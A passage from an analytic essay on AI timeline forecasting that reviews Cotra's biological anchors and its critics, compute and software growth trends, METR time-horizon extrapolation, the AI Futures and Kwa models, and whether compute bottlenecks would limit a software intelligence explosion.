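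The central argument against this approach is that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that you can't use the amount one needs to estimate the amount the other needs. Yudkowsky points out that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Computation is closer to thinking than electricity is, but the amount a task takes still depends on the method. Yudkowsky expected AGI's eventual builders to use an undiscovered method, so he thought the compute that today's methods would need for a brain-sized network was irrelevant.

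He also argues that these estimates have always put AGI a few decades away. He expected that two years before AGI arrived, someone would publish another estimate that still put it 30 years away.

Yudkowsky would consider the anchors just as uninformative if they had pointed to 2030. He did also think Cotra's date was too late, and *Biological Anchors* mentions that he once gave even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. But he treats this as a separate opinion, based on his own view of AI.

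One of Cotra's results illustrates the objection. Her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which she found consistent with what people could see at the time. But GPT-3 could write fluent English and couldn't navigate to a flower as a bee does, so it is hard to say what evidence would have contradicted that implication.

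### Replies to the objection

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms but thinks the method can still put a rough upper limit on when AI will arrive. If training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, however wastefully, that limit is the date when someone can afford to do it. He accepts that future developers may well use other methods, but a cleverer method could only bring AI forward, so the limit would still hold.

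I think this defence of using the anchors as a limit succeeds, but the limit is a soft one because the evolution anchor counts only the computation inside brains. A developer who had to repeat evolution would also need to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings, which might take far more computation. The defence also concedes a lot, because it makes 2052 a limit rather than a best guess, as Yudkowsky argues in his dialogue. Someone who expects better methods to arrive first should move the date earlier until they no longer expect this, and the anchors don't show how far to move it.

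Another reply is that different methods don't make the comparison useless. Aeroplanes fly very differently from birds, but engine power per kilogram was still a good guide to when powered flight would come, so a simple physical quantity can predict an invention even when nature and engineers use it differently. But aviation had physics to explain why power and weight matter and how much power lift requires. AI has no comparable theory of how much computation intelligence needs. Scaling laws come closest, but they only relate computation to prediction error.

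In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's character also replies to the argument from the record, saying that the method would have pointed to around 2050 even if someone had used it years earlier, so the date doesn't keep receding. With growth rates measured up to 2025, a later version of Cotra's model gives about 2030. That result counts against both sides, since the date neither stayed at 2050 nor remained 30 years away.

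Yudkowsky's expectation of a new method has also not come true so far. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander found only one important break in the trend since 2020, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. He doesn't count them as the shift Yudkowsky predicted, because they are still neural networks trained on huge amounts of data with huge amounts of compute. This counts against the claim that how much compute current methods need would be irrelevant, but it doesn't show that the brain was the right basis for the estimate. Alexander also credits Yudkowsky with a good argument for earlier dates, that either the current method would succeed soon or people would look hard for another one.

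Yudkowsky seems right that biology can't identify the compute requirement, and Cotra comes close to conceding this by using anchors that span 13 orders of magnitude. How much this uncertainty affects the date depends on how fast effective compute grows. Under Cotra's assumptions, it grows about 2.4-fold a year from 2025, and covering that range takes 34 years. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software improves threefold a year, it takes 11 years. With growth that fast, even a very uncertain estimate of the requirement limits the date to a fairly narrow range, and most of the information about the date comes from the growth rate.

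### Did the trends turn out as Cotra assumed?

Cotra's short-run forecasts of hardware and budgets came close to the size of the largest training run in 2025. A $1 billion run at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar comes to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest run that Epoch AI lists for that year, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10²⁶. This was partly luck, because a frontier run cost nearer $500 million and a dollar bought more compute than she expected, so the two errors offset each other. The estimate is still impressive, because the largest run of 2019 that Cotra knew of, AlphaStar's, was several thousand times smaller.

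Her growth rates did less well.

| Trend | Assumed by Cotra | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year, 2023–2025 |
| Spending on the largest run | About 1.4-fold a year after 2025 | 3.5-fold a year |
| Software progress | About 1.3-fold a year | 2- to 3-fold a year for pretraining, probably more with post-training |

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to software. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that Cotra and a later forecaster, Davidson, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year when it actually grew 10.7-fold. It also quotes Cotra's warning that she had spent less time on software progress than on any other part of the model. Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found a gain of 1.7-fold a year. She chose a slower rate because she thought researchers would progress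 faster on narrow tests they could aim at directly than on a transformative task that nobody could yet test.

The table shows roughly how much each mistake matters. It gives the year when a developer could afford the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, starting from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and counting software progress since 2020. It ignores the model's limits on spending and on further progress, which is one reason the first date is earlier than 2052.

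| Software progress | If compute grows as Cotra assumed (1.9-fold a year) | If compute grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year (Cotra) | 2044 | 2034 |
| 1.7-fold (the AlexNet study) | 2038 | 2032 |
| 2-fold | 2036 | 2031 |
| 3-fold | 2032 | 2030 |

Keeping the rate in the AlexNet study would have brought the date forward by six years. Raising software progress to threefold brings it forward by 12 years, and raising only the growth of compute brings it forward by 10. So spending matters almost as much as software, although *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes Cotra's spending assumption as close. It was close for the years up to 2025, but her model then had growth slowing sharply, which hasn't happened yet. If the supply of chips does start to limit training runs by about 2029, she may have been right about the slowdown but a few years early, and the dates in the last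 column will be too soon.

The dates in the bottom row could also be too early, especially in the column with slower growth in compute, because much of the threefold software gain may depend on ever-larger training runs.

### Which anchors have training runs passed?

Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so comparing recent training runs with them requires adjusting for software progress since then. If software improved two- to threefold a year for five years, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be equivalent to roughly 1.6 × 10²⁸ to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That exceeds the median of the lifetime anchor, but the short-horizon anchor is still 80 to 600 times larger, and the medium-horizon anchor is at least 200,000 times larger. If software had improved tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses for training as a whole, Grok 4 would have passed the short-horizon anchor too.

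AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so the lifetime anchor looks less likely than it did in 2020, but it isn't refuted, because Cotra gave it a long tail of higher values. Today's models are also surprisingly close to a human lifetime in training compute. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under 100 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra estimated a human brain performs while growing up.

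Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor is also ruled out. He cites METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Models' time horizons passed the range of seconds long ago and were approaching a full day when he wrote in February 2026. METR reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

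I don't think this evidence rules out the anchor, and it may support it. METR's horizon is the length of the tasks a model can do, while Cotra's is the amount of experience a model needs in training before it gets feedback. Her short-horizon hypothesis was that training mostly on brief problems might be enough, because the skills would carry over to longer ones. Developers have since spent most of their training compute on predicting one token at a time, about as short as a horizon gets, and the resulting models can do work that takes people a day. Reinforcement learning has added longer attempts, but so far with much less compute than Cotra's medium and long horizons would need.

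Cotra had predicted part of this. She thought models trained on short problems could automate more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do, including customer service, routine programming and looking up research papers. People now commonly use AI for all three. It is still unclear whether such training also leads to transformative AI, or whether some abilities, such as learning a new profession over several months, need the longer feedback that she thought evolution had selected for.

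Her choice of anchors mattered less than critics expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. The model's date therefore depended mostly on the trends, which she treated as certain. Alexander can't tell whether the cancellation was good design or luck. The model gave less than a 10% chance to AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect, and such a low probability had no good basis even in 2020.

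Cotra's model can give a very different answer when other people's estimates are used as inputs, and some forecasters had little trust in it. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) estimated future computing prices, spending and software progress. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, put these estimates into the model, which then gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%.

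Training runs may soon be large enough to test the short-horizon anchor properly. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4 and software improves two- to threefold a year, they will reach the anchor's median of 10³¹ FLOP between early 2027 and spring 2028. Developers may take longer, because they have lately preferred to use compute for experiments and customers. If runs go well past that level and AI still can't do most of the work people do, the longer horizons will look more likely. The next anchor on Cotra's list requires more than 100 times as much compute.

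## How do current forecasting models use compute trends?

Cotra's date depended mostly on the growth rates she assumed. To see how much each rate matters now, suppose an advanced capability needs a million times today's effective compute, a gap of six orders of magnitude. At Epoch AI's measured rates, growth in training spending adds 0.54 orders of magnitude a year and cheaper chips add 0.17. Software adds 0.48 if it improves threefold a year.

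years to wait = 6 ÷ (0.54 + 0.17 + 0.48) = 5.0

The table changes one trend at a time, then two together. "Chip progress halves" means price-performance grows 22% a year instead of 49%.

| What happens | Software improves 3-fold a year | Software improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| All trends continue | 5.0 years | 3.5 years |
| Chip progress halves | 5.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Spending stops growing after 3 years | 6.7 years | 3.7 years |
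| Both | 7.7 years | 4.0 years |

Slower chip progress delays advanced AI by about five months if budgets keep growing, and by a year if they stop growing, because chips then supply all the growth in training compute. With tenfold software progress, none of these changes makes much difference, since the gap has nearly closed by the time spending stops growing. Misjudging the size of the gap could matter more. One extra order of magnitude adds ten months if all trends continue, and 18 months if spending has already stopped growing.

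The three trends affect one another, although the calculation treats them as independent. Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so software progress would probably slow if compute grew more slowly. AI that helps with research could speed up software progress. Better AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips. The main forecasting models differ mostly in which of these links they include.

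### Adding the feedback loops

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, is the best-known extension of Cotra's work. Like Cotra, Davidson started with the compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. He also estimated the gap in effective compute between AI that could do 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do them all. His best guess was four orders of magnitude.

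In Davidson's model, as AI automates more work, investors pay for more chips and larger training runs, and AI does a growing share of the research on software and chip design. Both raise effective compute, which lets AI automate still more work. The main result concerns how long this process takes rather than when it happens. The model gives about an even chance that AI would go from automating 20% of tasks to 100% in less than three years.

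Davidson needed strong feedback to get that result, because he expected effective compute to grow only 3.6-fold a year beforehand. At that rate, growth of four orders of magnitude would take about seven years. At the rates in the first row of the table, it would take 3.4 years without any feedback.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends the loop to the whole economy. Effective compute determines how much work AI can automate, automation raises output, and the model calculates how much of that output is worth investing in further growth. Building faster costs more, which keeps investment from jumping suddenly. Because the model calculates spending on chips instead of taking it as an input, GATE is useful for studying whether AI could earn enough to pay for its own expansion. It gives no single date for advanced AI because users run scenarios with their own assumptions.

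### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows an imagined AI company month by month. In its compute forecast, the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, and the leading company's share also rises. This part has held up well, as it implied about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, by Epoch AI's count.

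In the scenario, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and then research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. Most of the acceleration comes from AI improving software. Chips determine how many AI researchers can run and how many experiments they can do.

The same group, the AI Futures Project, released a more formal model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It estimates how much effective compute is needed to produce an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, software progress depends on human labour, AI labour and compute for experiments. Labour and compute are only partial substitutes, so unlimited chips with the same staff would not bring unlimited progress. After the Automated Coder arrives, progress depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments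 to run. Forecasters supply compute growth as an input, and that growth slows after about 2030.

The original version set the requirement for an Automated Coder using METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained why this was unsatisfactory: nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would be long enough. They added two other methods. One extrapolates AI revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest form, the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate:

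months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which means May 2028. The formula includes the effect of compute only through the doubling time, so it can't show what would happen if chip supply grew more slowly.

The August update also made the full model simulate training runs, because a better algorithm has no effect on the leading AI until someone trains a model with it. This lowered the model's probability of very fast progress. Kokotajlo's overall median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, with a 90th percentile of 2070. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters took as a mildly encouraging sign of robustness.

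Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with only the best human ones.

Their main reason was METR's visit to Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was sure that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, a speed-up that large by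 November had less than a 4% chance.

They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves little weight because it comes from the small share of simulations that happened to fit one uncertain estimate for one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

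The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. According to *The Real World vs the Graphs*, an essay by Ramez Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. If they are right, compute accounts for more of the acceleration, and there is less support for the dates in 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

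### Kwa's eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and one of them can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler model with eight parameters, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has two equations:

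yearly gain in S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

The first equation describes software progress, where S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is human labour and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so the same staff can get twice as much done. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and compute help, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

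The second equation turns effective compute, C × S, into automation. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 100%. The parameter v determines how quickly automation rises. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. At the middle of that range, going from 50% automation to 99% takes about 500,000 times as much effective compute. Kwa assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Together, these make effective compute grow 13-fold a year, and at that rate the 500,000-fold increase would take about five years.

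The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. That is later than the five years suggest, because Kwa puts automation at only 25–50% in January 2026 and assumes that compute growth slows after 2029. Automation speeds up research in the meantime, but not enough to offset these two effects.

The date depends most on β and v. The balance between labour and compute matters little, since both grow quickly. Hardware could still matter, because Kwa gives compute a single growth path instead of a range. Compute supplies over a third of the 13-fold growth when measured in orders of magnitude. Kwa thinks any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress is deliberately slowed or hits a wall, which could include slower growth in compute from about 2030.

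### Extrapolating the time horizon

Forecasters can also skip the inputs and extend a trend in ability. METR's time horizon is the usual choice. Skilled people are timed on a set of mostly software tasks, and AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^s)

The chance is 50% when the task length equals the horizon, and the exponent s measures how steeply it falls as tasks get longer.

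*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. The table starts from their highest figure for public models, 27 hours, and counts a month of work as 167 hours and a year as 2,000.

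| Time horizon at 50% success | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One week of work | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| One month | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One year | October 2028 | July 2030 |

The horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. When METR revised its test set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for such uncertainty, and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

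At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 shifts a milestone's date by only about four months, much less than the difference between the two columns. The growth rate could still be biased if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

### Do benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work?

Naam argues that the chart gives a badly misleading picture of real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. From these figures, *The Real World vs the Graphs* calculates that AI completes 80% of tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates of this "80% horizon" based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June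 to October than forecasters would have expected, so the gap is widening.

METR had already conceded part of this. Its original paper reported much lower performance on messy tasks, and horizons at 80% success about a fifth as long as those at 50%. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, a March 2026 study found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a standard test. METR has also warned that the horizon describes how much human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work on its own. People who know a codebase well can finish a task up to ten times as fast as the skilled outsiders whom METR times, so some gap was to be expected.

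Naam also accepts that a constant gap would matter little under exponential growth, since seven doublings would close even a hundredfold gap. Much therefore depends on whether AI is improving more slowly at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives enough data for a rough check. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

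If a METR-style curve fits these numbers, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon barely rose, from about 13 minutes to 16. Both sides are therefore partly right, because AI got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. The fit uses only two points for each month, and staff may have given the models harder work as they improved, which would hide some progress.

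At 50% success, the gap between the benchmark and OpenAI's tasks is about twelvefold. If AI's time horizon on real research work starts at 2.2 hours and doubles every five months, it would reach a month around the middle of 2029, instead of September 2027. Reaching that horizon at 80% success would take longer. Naam's criticism is consistent with the exponential trend, but it implies that the most important milestones would come later, when compute may be growing more slowly.

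### What would a compute slowdown do to the trend?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, tries to answer this. It assumes that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A, and that compute for experiments, E, drives algorithmic progress:

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. For that rate to stay constant, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so algorithms improve at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of compute. If training and experiments take fixed shares of total compute, the growth rate of the horizon is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's.

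Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. Ten times as much training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was roughly the same in both families. The benefit showed signs of shrinking at the top end.

They then used OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens in the slow period. If the benefit of compute shrinks at larger scales, even a one-week horizon would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend, compared with two years later in the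 main version.

If the same rule applies to the calculation that opened this section, software progress slows in proportion to compute growth once spending stops growing, and the wait rises from 6.7 years to 11.4.

That is close to a worst case, because the theory leaves out AI's own contribution to research. Adding human researchers to the theory changes little. When Whitfill and colleagues did so, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But if AI can do the researchers' work, labour could grow much faster than compute and software progress could sustain itself, which the theory rules out.

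The evidence for strict proportionality has also weakened. From 2019 to 2025, compute and the horizon both grew steadily, so any other factor that grew steadily would have fitted just as well. Since then, the horizon has been doubling about twice as fast. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, and its spending plans implied a similar rate for 2026, so the growth rate of compute didn't double to match. A slowdown in compute would probably still delay the milestones, but by how much is very uncertain.

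### Trend or inputs?

Over the past two years, extrapolating the time horizon has worked better than modelling inputs because it captures every source of progress, including unmeasured ones. Input models had to predict how much reinforcement learning would add, and few did. But extrapolation can't anticipate a change in those sources. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet.

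Extrapolated dates also depend on whether the doubling time stays constant and on what horizon is needed to automate research. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the one-year horizon in the table would arrive in spring 2028 instead of October 2028, and the horizon would become infinite after three years. If each took 10% more time, a one-year horizon would arrive in spring 2029. Current data are not good enough to distinguish well between these cases, and nobody knows whether a one-year horizon on software tasks would be enough to automate research.

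The two approaches suit different periods. Chips and data centers are mostly settled until the end of 2027, so a forecaster loses little by extending the trend until then. For milestones after about 2029, a forecaster who extends a straight line on METR's chart is implicitly assuming that something will replace the growth in spending, and should say what it is.

### How have recent forecasts done?

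Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but they reached it in April.

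Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

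These errors were in forecasts of what AI can do, not of chip prices or training compute. Todd correctly expected that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software would all keep working. He says his forecasts were too low mainly because he doubted that the faster progress since 2024 would last and misread how test scores rise along a curve. The forecasters therefore went wrong mostly in predicting abilities from inputs.

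Revenue forecasts are the most closely related to hardware, because revenue pays for chips. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027 underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Anyone who used these forecasts to estimate how long developers could keep buying chips would have predicted a shortage of money too early.

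Some forecasts have matched or overestimated the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, compared with a result of 40.7%) but 20 percentage points too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027, so that scenario was somewhat too fast overall, even though its revenue figure was low. Todd's results cover a period when progress sped up, which favours the boldest predictions. They are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a return to the pace before 2024, but they provide little evidence about whether the current pace can continue if compute grows more slowly.

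## If AI does the research, does hardware still set the pace?

If spending on chips stops growing quickly around 2029, AI progress will slow unless something else drives it. The main candidate is AI that does AI research, which could keep finding better algorithms to run on chips that companies already own.

### How strong does the feedback have to be?

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes the simplest version of the loop. Once AI can do all AI research, a better algorithm lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. Those researchers find still better algorithms, which let the developer run even more researchers, and so on. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth examined this possibility in 2025 under the name "software intelligence explosion".

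Each improvement adds researchers, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. The returns parameter, r, compares the two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort, added up over time, doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1 ÷ r) times as much work as the last, and there are twice as many AI researchers to do it:

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1 ÷ r) ÷ 2

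If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work and twice as long, so progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the work and the number of researchers both double, so each doubling takes the same time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months, the number of chips never changes, and doubling the researchers always doubles the pace.

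| Returns (r) | Time to become 8 times as efficient | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 16 months | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 18 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 22 months | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 3.5 years | 510 years |

When r is close to 1, whether it is above or below 1 makes little difference at first. An eightfold gain in efficiency takes 16 months with r at 1.2 and 22 months with r at 0.8. With r at 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 20 months, which is impossible, so returns that start above 1 must eventually fall.

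Economists usually estimate r from history, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The estimate depends on what counts as effort. Suppose software efficiency triples in a year while a company's research staff doubles and its research compute quadruples. Then r is 1.6 if only staff count as effort, but 0.8 if only compute does. In a 2024 study, Erdil and colleagues found that returns could be above the threshold, but the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields.

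### What would a hundred times as many researchers achieve?

The simple loop leaves out the compute that researchers need to test their ideas. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. If extra researchers can't make up for that limit, progress runs into a compute bottleneck.

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one, with equal weight on both inputs, is

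research output = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

C is compute for experiments and L is research labour, human or AI. Both start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L. The table shows what happens when labour grows and compute stays at 1.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour |
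|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 30 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 |
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |

At an elasticity of 2, research that used to take ten years would take four months with a hundred times as much labour. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same research would take five years, and adding even more researchers would barely help.

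The elasticity also changes how high returns (r) must be for progress to keep speeding up, and Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, the threshold for r is still 1. If σ is 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of the work, because only labour grows. With a labour share of 55%, the threshold rises to 1.8. If σ is below 1, labour eventually stops mattering, and progress can accelerate without limit only if each discovery makes the next proportional gain easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because in that case a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

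### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity, σ, from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They inferred σ from how much more compute per employee a company buys when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The increase is large if the company can easily replace staff with compute.

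The estimate was 2.58, which means labour and compute are easy to substitute for each other. In the formula above, a hundredfold rise in labour would raise output 35-fold.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. They did this because researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this theory, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

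The estimates disagree because a unit of compute got cheaper while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute is the input, that share grew as the price fell, as one would expect if compute could replace staff. If experiments are the input, the share grew even though their price rose faster than wages, which suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

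The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which especially weakens the estimate based on that number. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest a very different ratio, with final training runs taking less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. One statistical result does favour the experiment version: adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the estimate enormously, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

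### Can researchers get more out of each experiment?

In reply to the bottleneck objection, Davidson, Eth and others argue that researchers can get more from a fixed supply of compute by thinking harder before each experiment, dropping weak ideas early and finding bugs before a run starts. The forum post *TastyBench* treats research taste as a multiplier on compute. It quotes a similar argument from AI 2027, whose forecasters expected sharply diminishing returns unless AI became better than people at choosing experiments.

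Researchers can also test ideas on smaller models. If results from a model a thousandth the size of the best one were reliable, a company could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant saving of this kind doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. To matter, the saving would have to keep growing, which could happen if AI kept getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Scale-dependent innovations make such predictions harder, since their benefits barely show in small models.

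Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. But if a company uses the same algorithms to build a more capable frontier model, the experiments needed to improve that model grow too, so the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run stays the same.

Research can speed up a lot before a bottleneck stops further acceleration. With σ at 0.8, labour and compute are hard enough to substitute that research speed has a ceiling, but that ceiling is 16 times the starting speed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* takes a similar middle position. Forethought expects a significant extra acceleration around the time AI surpasses the best human scientists, but rejects the view that progress will be extremely fast and sustained. It says the result depends heavily on guesswork.

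An elasticity of substitution near zero between compute and research labour seems implausible, because skilled researchers clearly get more from the same compute than unskilled ones. But companies have never tried anything close to a hundredfold or millionfold rise in labour, so an elasticity estimated from ordinary hiring decisions may not apply to a rise that large.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

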